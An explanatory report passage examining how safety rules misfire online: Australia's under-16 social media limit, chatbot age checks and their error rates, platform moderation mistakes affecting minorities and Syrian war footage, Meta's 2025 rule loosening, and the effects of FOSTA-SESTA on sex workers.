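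Other changes were smaller. Children used messaging services and online games more often, and the share using BeReal, a photo-sharing app not on the regulator's list, rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. Holt (2026) noted in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that their use of AI chatbots showed no statistically significant change.

The survey had no comparison group, so the limit may not explain every change. The second round took place in March and April, after the summer holidays, when the children were a few months older. Since older children are more likely to have accounts, the limit may have cut ownership by slightly more than the table shows.

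An independent team, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), studied adolescents on both sides of the age limit in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, published in the medical journal BMJ. They judged that neither daily use nor time spent had changed substantively. Central FM's *Worrying study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference* reports that daily use stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, and that between 54% and 68% of underage users were still using their own accounts.

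### Teenagers who depend on online contact

Critics of age limits worry most about teenagers who have few people to talk to nearby, including many gay and transgender teenagers and those in remote places. An online account may give them company or advice that they cannot get at home.

The Australian figures cannot yet confirm or dismiss this worry. In the three-month survey, 65.4% of children said the limit had made no difference. A small proportion said they found it harder to communicate or felt less connected, while others reported better relationships and less pressure to be online. The researchers found little change in average wellbeing, but an average over 803 children can hide serious losses for a few, and only 11 were recorded as trans or gender diverse. eSafety plans to compare LGBTIQ+ children, First Nations children, disabled children and those in remote areas once it has larger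 samples.

Most children who had accounts kept them, so even a larger sample at three months would mostly have measured the effects of an unenforced limit. Any harm to isolated teenagers should grow as the age checks improve.

### What the regulators answer

eSafety's main reply is that the policy has hardly begun. Its researchers wrote that the conditions needed for the law to work had not yet been met, because platforms had failed to check ages properly. By March 2026 the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. A limit that half the remaining account holders had never encountered can't be judged by its effect on their mental health. Amrit Kaur Purba made a similar point in a commentary on the BMJ study, quoted in Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's ban, youth still use social media daily*: "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing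 one".

The regulator also expects a limit to work partly by changing what children and parents regard as normal. If only one parent refuses a 13-year-old an account, she may be cut off from her classmates, and a rule for everyone removes that risk. The survey gives this argument some support. The share of children who thought that those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, and the share of parents who felt pressure to go along with other parents fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. About two-thirds of parents supported the limit both before and after it began.

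eSafety adds that small average effects can matter when they reach a whole population. On privacy, it says that the law does not prescribe a single technology or require platforms to collect more personal information than they need, as The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) reported. The government has compared the limit to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Few people would abolish that because some teenagers still drink.

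In the UK, Ofcom argues that age checks work on the sites that install them properly but fall short across the market as a whole because other sites don't. It favours more enforcement, and has opened investigations covering 88 adult sites, 73% of which then added checks or blocked British users. It also found that a check typically cost the companies analysed about six pence, so expense is a weak excuse for a large platform. Google and Bing have agreed to explore ways of making sites without checks harder to find.

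These are good reasons not to declare the limits a failure, but weaker reasons to expect success, since better enforcement would increase the harms along with the benefits. The drinking-age comparison also overlooks that a 15-year-old who is refused a beer does not lose a way to talk to her friends. Other governments are going ahead without waiting for the two-year Australian evaluation. The UK announced its own ban for under-16s in June 2026 and expects it to begin in spring 2027.

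### Chatbots and the teenagers who confide in them

Eight in ten British children now use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), and some turn to them for companionship. Pressure for age limits on these services grew after several deaths. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk with invented characters. His mother sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that August. The families also objected to how the chatbots had answered their sons, which is a separate issue from age limits.

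Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025, after briefly limiting their daily chat time, and offered them tools for making stories and videos instead. Age is only a rough guide to who is at risk, so the limit excludes a 17-year-old who writes fantasy adventures with a character but admits a lonely 19-year-old who talks to one all night. It also took a companion away from the teenagers most attached to it. Some of them may be better off, but others may have moved to a service with fewer safeguards.

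OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT but restricts what they get. Its age prediction system, announced in September 2025 and introduced widely from January 2026, estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the stated age, the age of the account and the times when the person is active. Users it takes to be minors get a version with tighter limits on content such as sexual role-play and graphic violence. When the system is unsure, it is meant to treat the user as a minor, and an adult can restore the full version by proving their age. A teenager who keeps a restricted service has less reason to leave for an unrestricted one. But a teenager whom the system takes for an adult, like the ten-year-old on Facebook, gets an adult's settings, and the company has no sign that anything is wrong.

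American legislators have proposed both approaches. A California law signed in October 2025 requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to software, and to take steps against sexually explicit material. Because these duties apply only to users the operator knows are minors, they could give companies a reason not to find out users' ages, as COPPA did for websites. On the same day, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companion chatbots for children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom feared it could amount to a ban on minors using such tools. In the US Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that month to ban AI companions for minors and make companies verify every user's age, which would require adults to prove their age too.

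### How age checks go wrong

All of these limits now depend on software that mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. If a service has one million users, 100,000 of them minors, a detector that catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults will miss 10,000 minors and flag 45,000 adults.

| Users | Number | Flagged as minors | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|---|
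| Minors | 100,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Adults | 900,000 | 45,000 | 855,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 135,000 | 865,000 |

On a service with a million users, 100,000 of them minors, an age detector that flags 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults would flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults. One in three of the people flagged would be an adult. If only 20,000 of the users were minors, the detector would flag 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so nearly three in four restrictions would fall on adults. Its error rates would be the same, but there would be fewer minors to find.

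Adults bear nearly all the wrongful restrictions, although the rule exists to protect children. The detector also misses 10,000 minors, who get the adult service. Whether they are worse off than they would have been without the detector depends on whether the company keeps its general safeguards or relaxes them because it believes that everyone the detector did not flag is an adult.

The average error rate also doesn't show which adults are wrongly flagged. If 60,000 of the 900,000 adults are aged 18 to 20 and the detector flags half of them, they account for 30,000 of the 45,000 mistakes, and the rate for everyone over 20 is under 2%. The minors it misses would probably be mostly 16 and 17. Such errors are unavoidable when software estimates age from a face. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first comparison of these programs in a decade. The best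 of the six it tested was wrong by about three years on average for one large set of photographs, and errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's.

The usual remedy for errors in age estimates is a challenge age, as when a shop asks anyone who looks under 25 for identification. A service that sets it at 21 lets through people who look 21 or older and asks everyone else for other proof of age. Among the services Ofcom examined, 21 was the most common choice, but four of the five social media services that put adult content behind a check estimated ages from faces without a challenge age. A challenge age lets fewer 17-year-olds through but makes more 19-year-olds find a document. People without identity papers may be unable to do so.

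Results from live services can't be turned into error rates, because nobody knows the true ages of the people tested. On average, the analysed services found 57.8% of those who completed a check to be over 18 or above the challenge age. The rest were an unknown mix of children and young-looking adults.

There is even less evidence on whether errors differ between groups. Half of the 32 services told Ofcom about tests of accuracy across demographic groups, but only two gave figures broken down by characteristics such as sex or skin tone. Services generally called the differences modest. Several relied on a supplier's tests and gave Ofcom no details of the data behind them.

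Some platforms, such as OpenAI's, infer age from behaviour instead of asking for a face or a document. Ofcom compared the number of users that four social media services treated as children with its own estimates of how many children used them. In some cases the services' numbers were consistently lower. Ofcom's estimates included people who were not logged in, which may explain part of the gap, but the regulator concluded that some services may have missed a significant proportion of their child users. Ofcom is investigating TikTok, according to DIGIT.

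People who are wrongly flagged need a way to object, but often don't have one. Some services only let users repeat the check that had failed them, and only six of the 32 could say how many appeals they had upheld. Appealing can also put users' privacy at risk. In 2025, a breach at a company that handled customer service for Discord, a chat platform, may have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, which the company had been using to review appeals about age.

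## Platform rules on nudity, slurs and violent images

In 2008, Facebook's rules for deleting content fitted on one page. Staff had to remove listed items, such as nudity and pictures of Hitler, and anything else that made them "feel uncomfortable". Dave Willner, who joined the content team that year and reviewed about 15,000 photographs a day, found these rules too loose, and he oversaw the writing of a 15,000-word rulebook before he left in 2013. Angwin and Grassegger (2017) heard this history from Willner and other former employees for *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech*. They based their account of the later rules on internal training documents that their investigative newsroom, ProPublica, had reviewed.

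In Kaplow's terms, Facebook had replaced a standard with rules, for good reasons. By 2017 about 4,500 reviewers were making millions of decisions a day, often within seconds. Reviewers on different continents will disagree much more often about whether a post is hateful than about whether it names a race. Content moderation, meaning a platform's removal, hiding or restriction of what its users post, therefore relies heavily on proxies. Companies later trained software to apply many of the same rules, which left fewer people able to notice when a proxy gave the wrong result.

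### White men and black children

In one training slide, Facebook asked which of three groups (female drivers, black children and white men) it protected from hate speech, and the correct answer was white men.

Reviewers had to delete slurs, calls for violence and several other kinds of attack on people defined by race, sex, gender identity, religion, national origin, ethnicity, sexual orientation, or serious disability or disease. White men were protected because race and sex were both on the list. A group defined by one listed trait and one unlisted trait counted as a "subset", which users had much more freedom to attack. Black children were a subset because age was not on the list, according to a ProPublica follow-up.

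The company adopted the subset rule because groups such as female drivers did not seem to need protection, and it preferred to allow speech in doubtful cases. Without a rule like this, reviewers might have had to delete rude remarks about French waiters. But under the rule, reviewers consider how a post describes its target, not why the author is attacking it. Someone who abuses black children is usually attacking them for being black, so the abuse is still racist even though it is aimed only at children.

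The rule also allowed attacks on a protected group if an adjective narrowed the target to some of its members. After a terrorist attack in London in 2017, the US congressman Clay Higgins called for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims, and reviewers left the post up because it targeted only a subset of Muslims. But when the Boston poet and Black Lives Matter activist Didi Delgado wrote "All white people are racist", Facebook deleted the post and disabled her account for a week. Even if Higgins meant only terrorists, it is hard to explain why the rule treated a general complaint about racism as worse than a call to kill.

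Danielle Citron, a law professor, told the reporters that rules of this type "protect the people who least need it". Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of policy, replied that the company wanted consistent standards worldwide and that these would not always produce perfect results. Her answer has some merit, because a list that treats all races alike spares reviewers from deciding which groups are oppressed in each country, a decision many governments would try to influence. But a rule against attacking any race will also catch many people describing the race they believe has wronged them.

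Some deletions broke Facebook's own rules. Leslie Mac, who ran a subscription service supporting Black activists, lost access to her account after telling white people that their silence about racism was violence. Facebook apologised and restored it once the news site TechCrunch wrote about her. The company audited every reviewer's work each week to check whether they followed the rules, which could catch a mistake like this one but not a bad rule, such as the one about Black children.

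### Breast cancer photographs on Instagram

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink image on Instagram for "Pink October", a breast cancer campaign. The image contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered female nipples. A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort new items into categories, detected nudity and removed the post.

Facebook, which owned Instagram, made an exception to its nudity ban for breast cancer awareness. Its software nevertheless removed an Instagram post after failing to recognise the Portuguese words for "breast cancer" in the image, according to *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, a decision by the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its moderation. The user appealed to Facebook without success. The company restored the post in December, after the Board had taken up the case, and argued that there was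 nothing left to decide. The Board replied that the post had been missing throughout the October campaign.

Facebook said it restricted nudity because some users dislike it and because a ban helps keep out sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented. The Board observed that separate rules already forbade both kinds of image. It also pointed out that the nudity rule treated female nipples differently from male ones, so inaccurate enforcement would mainly affect women. This unequal burden follows from the wording of the rule, so no survey is needed to establish it. Women who would have seen the photographs also lost a warning about a disease that is easier to treat when found early.

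An exception helps only if whoever applies the rule can recognize the cases it covers. A reviewer who read Portuguese would have understood the post immediately, much as Schauer's waiter can see that a dog is guiding someone. The Board accepted that platforms need automation, especially to remove abuse images quickly. But it wanted users to have access to a human reviewer, and it wanted Facebook to audit samples of its automated removals.

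In July 2021 the company, soon to rename itself Meta, improved its software's ability to recognise text about breast cancer. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that over 30 days in early 2023 the change helped send 2,500 items to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically. Some of those items may still have deserved removal. The fix was also incomplete. The Board later ruled on another post, about breast self-examination, and Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Breast Self Exam* (2024) links that case to the Board's recommendations in the Brazilian one.

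A rule about female nipples also requires somebody to decide who is female. An American couple who identify as transgender and non-binary appeared bare-chested in two Instagram posts, one in 2021 and one in 2022, and Instagram removed both. The Oversight Board overturned both removals and asked Meta to base the rule on clear criteria that respect human rights.

### Gay and lesbian videos in Restricted Mode

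YouTube introduced Restricted Mode in 2010 for schools and others who wanted more control over what they saw. It hides videos on mature subjects, including profanity, violence, addiction and eating disorders. In March 2017 the video-maker Rowan Ellis pointed out that it also hid many videos about same-sex relationships. YouTube published an apology that month, *Restricted Mode* (2017), in which it admitted that its system had misjudged videos such as "Coming Out To Grandma". It added that only about 1.5% of daily views came from people using the mode.

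The next month YouTube said it had found and fixed an engineering fault. The fix made 12 million more videos available in Restricted Mode, including hundreds of thousands with LGBTQ+ content, according to PR Daily's *YouTube strengthens relationships with LGBTQ and teenage users*. LGBTQ+ videos therefore made up roughly 2% to 8% of the videos the fault had hidden. This proves that the filter wrongly hid many of them, but not that it hid them more often than other videos, because nobody outside YouTube knew what share of all its videos had LGBTQ+ content.

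Even if YouTube's Restricted Mode wrongly hid videos on every subject at the same rate, some viewers may have lost more than others. A pupil who can't find one harmless music video can watch another, but a gay pupil at a school that used the mode might have found hardly anything about people like herself. Children also lose something when the filter works as YouTube intended. The mode is meant to protect young people such as a girl with an eating disorder, but it hides discussions of her illness along with videos that might make it worse.

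Engadget's *YouTube fixes Restricted Mode issue censoring LGBTQ+ videos* (2017) reported that YouTube had conceded Restricted Mode would never be perfect and had created a complaint form. The form is useful to video-makers who check how their own work appears. Pupils are less likely to use it, since they can't complain about a video they don't know exists.

### War footage from Syria

In August 2017, after pressure from the British government, YouTube announced that it would use machine learning to find terrorist videos (Huddleston 2017, *YouTube Is Using Machine Learning to Combat Terror Content*). Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues, in a joint publication by three digital rights and human rights groups, explain that such a system learns from videos that a company considers extremist, such as those of the Islamic State group, and then flags new videos that resemble them.

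A post's resemblance to violent propaganda is weak evidence that the poster supports the violence. A killer may film an execution to frighten people, and an activist may post the same recording to accuse him. Syrians uploaded an enormous amount of such footage because few foreign journalists could reach the war.

Reports conflict on how much documentation of the Syrian war YouTube removed in 2017. The Intercept (2017) wrote that YouTube had shut down 900 groups and individuals documenting the war. The New Arab cites Hadi al-Khatib, co-founder of the Syrian Archive, which saves copies of war footage, as having reviewed about 900 groups and individuals and found that YouTube had closed some 180 channels. The lower figure is more credible because al-Khatib kept the database, and the higher figure looks like a misreading of it. His group had by then persuaded YouTube to restore about 20 channels,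 which together held some 400,000 videos.

Archives that copied material before it disappeared can measure how much is gone. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* gathered counts from the Syrian Archive and its sister project for Yemen, and checked the links in the organization's own reports.

| Collection, checked in April or June 2020 | Items | No longer online | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian Archive, YouTube videos | 1,748,358 | 361,061 | 21% |
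| Yemeni Archive, YouTube videos | 444,199 | 61,236 | 14% |
| Syrian Archive, tweets | 1,039,566 | 121,178 | 12% |
| Yemeni Archive, tweets | 192,998 | 15,860 | 8% |
| Posts cited in Human Rights Watch reports | 5,396 | 619 | 11% |

Users deleted some of these items or made them private, so the table gives an upper limit on what the platforms removed. But YouTube alone had restored more than 650,000 videos with the Syrian Archive's help by March 2021, according to AFP's *Activists in race to save digital trace of Syria war* (2021). The restorations show that YouTube had made many mistakes and was willing to correct them.

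The people these removals hurt most included victims of the terrorists the rule targeted. Islamic State executed Al-Mutez Billah, a 21-year-old Syrian who had filmed its abuses. Three years later YouTube's software erased his page, and he could no longer ask for it to be restored. Human Rights Watch knew of at least ten cases in which videos or photographs from social media had helped European prosecutors convict people linked to war crimes in Syria and Iraq. The International Criminal Court based its 2017 arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli largely on seven videos of killings, some posted by his own unit.

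Al-Werfalli's case shows why an exception for human rights activists would not be enough. His own unit posted the videos, and a platform could reasonably remove them. Human Rights Watch accepts that companies should take down material that could incite violence, and proposes that they save it in an independent archive for investigators. American companies already do something similar with child sexual abuse material, which they remove, keep for 90 days and report to a national centre. An archive would preserve evidence regardless of who posted it or why, but Syrians would still lose public access to what one of Al-Mutez Billah's friends called "an entire archive of our life".

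Uneven rules make the problem worse. In *Double Standards in Social Media Content Moderation* (2021), the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal research institute, compared the written policies of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. It concluded that the companies wrote broad rules on terrorism, which affected Muslims most, and narrower rules on hate speech and harassment. Comparing the policies' wording can't show how many posts each rule removes or how many of those removals are mistakes.

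### Asking people who lost posts

Researchers outside the companies seldom see deleted posts, so they often ask users about them. In 2019 Salty, an online newsletter for women, transgender and non-binary people, surveyed its own readers about Instagram and concluded that the platform policed queer people and women of colour more heavily than others. The survey is good evidence that such removals happen but only weak evidence of how often, because readers who had lost posts had the most reason to answer and Salty had no random sample of other users for comparison.

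Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) compared different groups' experiences of moderation in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*. They asked 909 American adults from an online panel whether, in the past year, a platform had taken down their posts or account for reasons they disagreed with. They recruited extra transgender people, members of ethnic minorities and conservatives, then used regression to separate the effects of race, gender, politics, age, income and education.

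| Group | Lost a post | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Politically moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Everyone surveyed | 29% | 12% |

Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to have lost an account (16% compared with 10%), but the two groups did not differ significantly in lost posts. The study's abstract does not distinguish between these two results.

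In a second survey, the researchers asked 207 conservative, transgender or Black people what the platforms had removed. Fourteen of the 70 conservatives described posts containing plainly false information, compared with two of the 66 transgender respondents. Fourteen transgender respondents described posts that a platform had removed as "adult" although they seemed to follow its guidelines, compared with two conservatives. One transgender respondent had posted a selfie with a taped chest on Tumblr, which banned adult content in 2018, and another had lost pictures of cats. Eleven of the 100 Black respondents had lost posts about racism or racial justice, compared with one conservative.

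The contrast suggests that similar removal rates can hide different problems. The researchers concluded that platforms had mostly been right to remove the conservatives' posts and had often wronged the other two groups. They judged the posts without seeing them, relying on descriptions from people who all thought the removals were unfair. The researchers acknowledged that they were all politically liberal and tried to set this aside. The numbers are also small, since 14 of 66 people is only about a fifth of the group.

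Self-reports can show who feels wronged, what they say they lost and what they did next. One Black respondent whose post on racism had disappeared said she had moved to a platform she considered safer. Surveys can't measure the false positive rate, because researchers don't know how many harmless posts each person wrote or how many of the deleted posts were harmless. People who lose posts may simply post more than others. Respondents also can't report moderation they didn't notice, such as when a platform left a post up but showed it to almost nobody.

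For *(In)visible moderation* (2022), Thach, Mayworm and colleagues spent five weeks observing a Reddit forum for transgender men and live broadcasts on Twitch. Even while watching moderation as it happened, they could often see that a moderator had deleted something but not what it had said.

Appeals are also an imperfect guide to wrongful removals. In the first three months of 2020 Facebook removed 6.3 million items as terrorist propaganda, and users appealed 180,100 of the removals. According to Human Rights Watch, the company restored 22,900 items on appeal and 199,200 that nobody had appealed. Successful appeals therefore accounted for only about one in ten of the mistakes Facebook corrected.

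Companies have better data than outside researchers but do not always want to study it. Haimson and colleagues cite a report that Facebook researchers tested a proposed automated system for Instagram in 2019 and found it 50% more likely to disable Black users' accounts than white users'. Managers halted the research and later introduced a similar system without testing it for racial bias.

### When platforms remove too little

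Many users who lose posts do not want less moderation. Transgender respondents to the 2021 survey complained that platforms deleted their angry replies to abuse and left the abuse up. In August 2021, the Twitch streamer RekItRaven started a campaign for better protection after a "hate raid", in which attackers flood a streamer's live chat with abuse.

The gravest case is Myanmar, where the military used Facebook to dehumanise the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, while soldiers murdered and raped Rohingya people and burned their villages. More than 740,000 people fled to Bangladesh from 2017 onward. Facebook later admitted that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. An expert on Myanmar told Human Rights Watch that the company had too few moderators who read Burmese and that its software could not read a common Burmese font. Incitement stayed online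 as a result. In Brazil, a similar failure to read the language led to the removal of a cancer warning.

### Meta loosens its rules

In January 2025 Meta switched off much of the software that searched Facebook, Instagram and Threads for less serious violations, and relied more on users to report them. It also narrowed its hate-speech rule. Fortune (2025) reported that users may now call gay and transgender people mentally ill, which Meta justified by pointing to political and religious debate. Blackface and Holocaust denial remained forbidden. Schneider (2025) noted in *Meta removes many hate speech protections* that the company had also deleted a statement that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion".

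These changes could both help and harm the same person. A transgender woman might have fewer harmless posts removed by automated systems, but the narrower rule lets strangers insult her. The digital rights group EFF welcomed the effort to reduce mistakes but condemned the narrower rule, noting that Meta had applied its new tolerance selectively.

Meta said it had halved its mistakes by the first quarter of 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction in the United States at more than 75%. Social Media Today objected that a company that removes less will make fewer mistakes. Automatic removals did fall by about half, from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after. If mistakes also fell by half, each removal was as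 likely to be wrong as before. A 75% fall would mean accuracy had improved, provided US removals fell no more than removals overall.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted in the third quarter of 2025. The error rate stayed about the same in the fourth quarter, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled it. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) instead gives the share of removals that were correct, which in mid-2026 was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Both can be true because almost all posts are harmless and stay up. But roughly one removal in eleven on Facebook was a mistake, and on a service that handles hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, even 0.1% could mean 200 million errors. These figures are averages across all users, so they can't show whether Black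 or transgender people still bear more than their share of the mistakes.

Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Bullying accounted for 0.07–0.08% of Facebook views in the first quarter of 2025, up slightly from 0.06–0.07%, according to Briefly's *Meta says online harassment is up and false flags are down*. Violent and graphic content rose much more, from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.20–0.21% by mid-2026. Meta attributed the early rise partly to its efforts to avoid mistakes and the latest one to world events. It had also said it would start using AI to measure prevalence, so the latest figures may not be strictly comparable with earlier ones.

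The prevalence Meta reports is a weak test of whether minorities suffered, because Meta counts only what its current rules forbid. Meta told WIRED magazine that hate speech had remained stable throughout 2025, but it had just narrowed those rules. Calling gay people mentally ill, which the rules now allow, could have become far more common without affecting the figure. For bullying, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts only cases that a reviewer can recognise without knowing the context.

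The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI models to classify nearly 8 million Facebook comments, applying the same method before and after the change. The comments were on the pages of 100 members of the US House of Representatives, half from each party. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports steep rises in the number of abusive comments. But Meta had also begun recommending more political content, and the total number of comments in the sample rose from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. The change in abusive comments is less alarming when measured as a share of all comments.

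| Type of comment | Six months before | Six months after | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | about 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

Threats and hate became about 70% more common as a share of comments, while bullying did not change. The total number of threats still matters to a politician who has to read four times as many. But the policy change coincided with the start of a new presidency, which may have made commenters angrier, and the classification was only about 79% accurate. Members of Congress are also not representative of the people hate-speech rules protect.

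The campaign groups UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out surveyed about 7,000 users in 2025. Most said they felt less protected and expected harmful content to increase. The groups opposed the change and recruited people likely to share their concern, so their survey has the same weakness as Salty's. It still records real fear among people the old rule covered, some of whom said they now censored themselves. Meta's mistaken removals do not include posts that users withhold out of fear, though these are missing from the platform just as deleted posts are.

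Meta's nudity figures suggest that platforms don't always have to choose between removing too much and removing too little. In the first half of 2026, Meta used large language models on Facebook to catch adult nudity that its older systems had missed, and prevalence fell by roughly 30%. Software that can read the words on a picture as well as recognise a nipple could also have let the Brazilian cancer warning through. Nobody can tell whether Meta's systems now allow such posts unless the company publishes separate error rates for nudity, broken down by women and men.

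## The 2018 US law against prostitution advertising online

Platforms also remove posts because they fear lawsuits and prosecution. In 2018 the US Congress increased this legal risk by passing a law against websites that help sex traffickers. Most people call the law FOSTA-SESTA, after the two bills it combined, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act and the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act.

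Congress meant the 2018 law to protect victims of sex trafficking, which federal law defines as using force, fraud or coercion to make an adult sell sex, or causing anyone under 18 to sell sex by any means. Adults who sell sex willingly used many of the same websites, and most of the evidence that the law did harm comes from these adults.

### Backpage and the immunity of websites

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. It never protected them from federal criminal charges, but it stopped many victims from suing.

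Backpage, a classified advertising site, became the largest online market for prostitution after Craigslist closed its "adult" section in 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general. Traffickers used Backpage to advertise children. When victims and others sued the company, judges dismissed most of the cases because section 230 or the First Amendment protected it. Senator Rob Portman, who led an investigation of Backpage, argued that Congress had never intended section 230 to cover businesses that knowingly helped traffickers. He pointed out that reports of suspected child sex trafficking to a national centre had risen by 846% between 2010 and 2015, and blamed Backpage for much of the rise. Reports can also increase because people report more of the crime that occurs. But victims had a real grievance, because a girl whom a trafficker had advertised often could not successfully sue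 the site that ran the advertisement.

The House of Representatives passed the law by 388 votes to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2. It made three main changes:

- Victims and state prosecutors can bring trafficking cases against websites despite section 230.
- Knowingly assisting, supporting or facilitating sex trafficking counts as taking part in it.
- Running a website with intent to promote or facilitate "the prostitution of another person" is a federal crime. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the site promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or if its operator recklessly disregards the fact that it contributed to trafficking.

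The new crime uses prostitution as a proxy for trafficking. Justice Department officials quoted in GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) said that online advertisements rarely if ever reveal that someone is forcing the person to sell sex. A prosecutor can much more easily prove that a site promoted prostitution than that the people advertised on it were forced. But the offence also covers a site whose advertisers all work willingly.

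Section 230 was already giving Backpage less protection before FOSTA-SESTA became law. In spring 2018 judges in Massachusetts and Florida let lawsuits against the company go ahead, on evidence that it had helped users post trafficking advertisements. On 6 April federal authorities seized the site, and prosecutors charged its operators under older racketeering and money-laundering laws. The president signed FOSTA-SESTA on 11 April.

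### How the safety forums closed

A website's staff usually can't tell from a prostitution advertisement whether the person in it is a trafficking victim. A company that allowed these advertisements now risked lawsuits and prison sentences, often for a small part of its business. The safest course was to close the whole section that carried them, because checking posts more carefully did not clearly reduce the risk. A moderator who noticed a suspicious post might give the company the knowledge that made it liable. Senator Ron Wyden proposed an amendment to protect companies in that situation, but the Senate voted it down.

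Craigslist shut all its US personal ads after the Senate vote, including those from people looking for a date, and explained that "any tool or service can be misused". A small dating site for furries, people interested in cartoon-like animal characters, also closed. Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist, lost the Craigslist listings through which he found clients. Sex workers lost VerifyHim, a site that helped them check new clients. Other sites carried "bad-date lists", where sex workers warned one another about violent men. Because such services make prostitution safer, a cautious lawyer could see them as facilitating it.

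Several large platforms tightened their rules on sexual material around the time of the law, and critics attribute some of those changes to it, including Tumblr's ban on adult content. The link is hard to establish because platforms had restricted sexual content before 2018 and had other reasons to do so.

Prosecutors took more than a year to charge anyone with the new crime. The closures resulted from what companies thought the law might mean, so an acquittal could not correct them.

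### How investigators' work changed

GAO found that between 2014 and 2020 federal prosecutors brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who controlled prostitution websites. Only one, against the owner of cityxguide.com, used the aggravated form of the new offence. In an earlier case that used the basic form, the judge acquitted the defendant of that charge before it reached the jury. Prosecutors told GAO that the law was new, that it did not apply to conduct before April 2018, and that older laws had worked well. Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate by new GAO* (2021) reported that critics felt vindicated by these findings.

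Online prostitution advertising continued, but many operators moved their sites abroad, mainly to Europe, to avoid American prosecutors. Advertising spread across many sites, and no single one replaced Backpage nationally. Sex workers lost some of the forums where they rated clients, and buyers relied more on "hobby boards", where they review the people they have paid for sex.

According to a 2019 FBI document, the bureau's ability to identify and locate trafficking victims and their traffickers fell significantly after the seizure of Backpage. Investigators had known the site well, and it generally answered legal requests for information, whereas getting evidence from a foreign company can take months or years.

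This is the most direct evidence that trafficked people lost something, but it points to harm from the seizure more than from FOSTA-SESTA, because prosecutors took Backpage down without the new law. GAO concluded that nobody can separate the effects of the seizure and the law, which came five days apart. The law probably contributed by giving other operators a further reason to leave the country.

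### What sex workers reported

For *Erased*, a 2020 report published by a collective of sex workers and their allies, Blunt and Wolf surveyed two groups about 18 months after the law passed. They reached 98 people online through Twitter and DecrimNY, a coalition of groups that work with sex workers in New York. They then interviewed 38 members of an organisation in western Massachusetts for low-income and street-based sex workers who use drugs.

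| Share of respondents | Online group | Street-based group |
|---|---|---|
| Economic situation less stable after April 2018 | 72% | 19% |
| Experienced violence at any time before April 2018 | 36% | 23% |
| Experienced violence after April 2018 | 34% | 14% |
| Trafficked at some time, by their own definition | 10% | 23% |

In the online group, 81% had difficulty advertising and 21% had lost access to online safety information. Two in five had found more than half their clients through Backpage, which let them advertise for free, and nearly half could not afford to pay for an advertisement elsewhere. Few of the street-based workers knew what the law was, and many had never relied on the internet, but 40% of the street-based group had noticed more people working on the street.

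The report's evidence on violence is weaker than its text suggests. According to the text, 33.8% of online respondents reported an increase in violence from clients, but in the table 33.8% is the share who had experienced any violence since April 2018. The figure for the period before April 2018 covers each person's whole life up to then, while the later figure covers less than two years. Work may have become more dangerous if almost as many people suffered violence in a much shorter time. But the survey didn't ask how often violence happened, so it can't show whether the rate rose.

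The way respondents were recruited also limits what the survey can show. People who follow sex workers' campaigns are more likely to have heard of the law and to blame it for a bad year. But an online survey misses anyone who has lost internet access or left the trade, and traffickers may not let their victims answer one. Most online respondents were white women under 35. The survey is good evidence that some sex workers lost much of their income, but it doesn't show what share of all sex workers did.

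### Online advertising and killings of women

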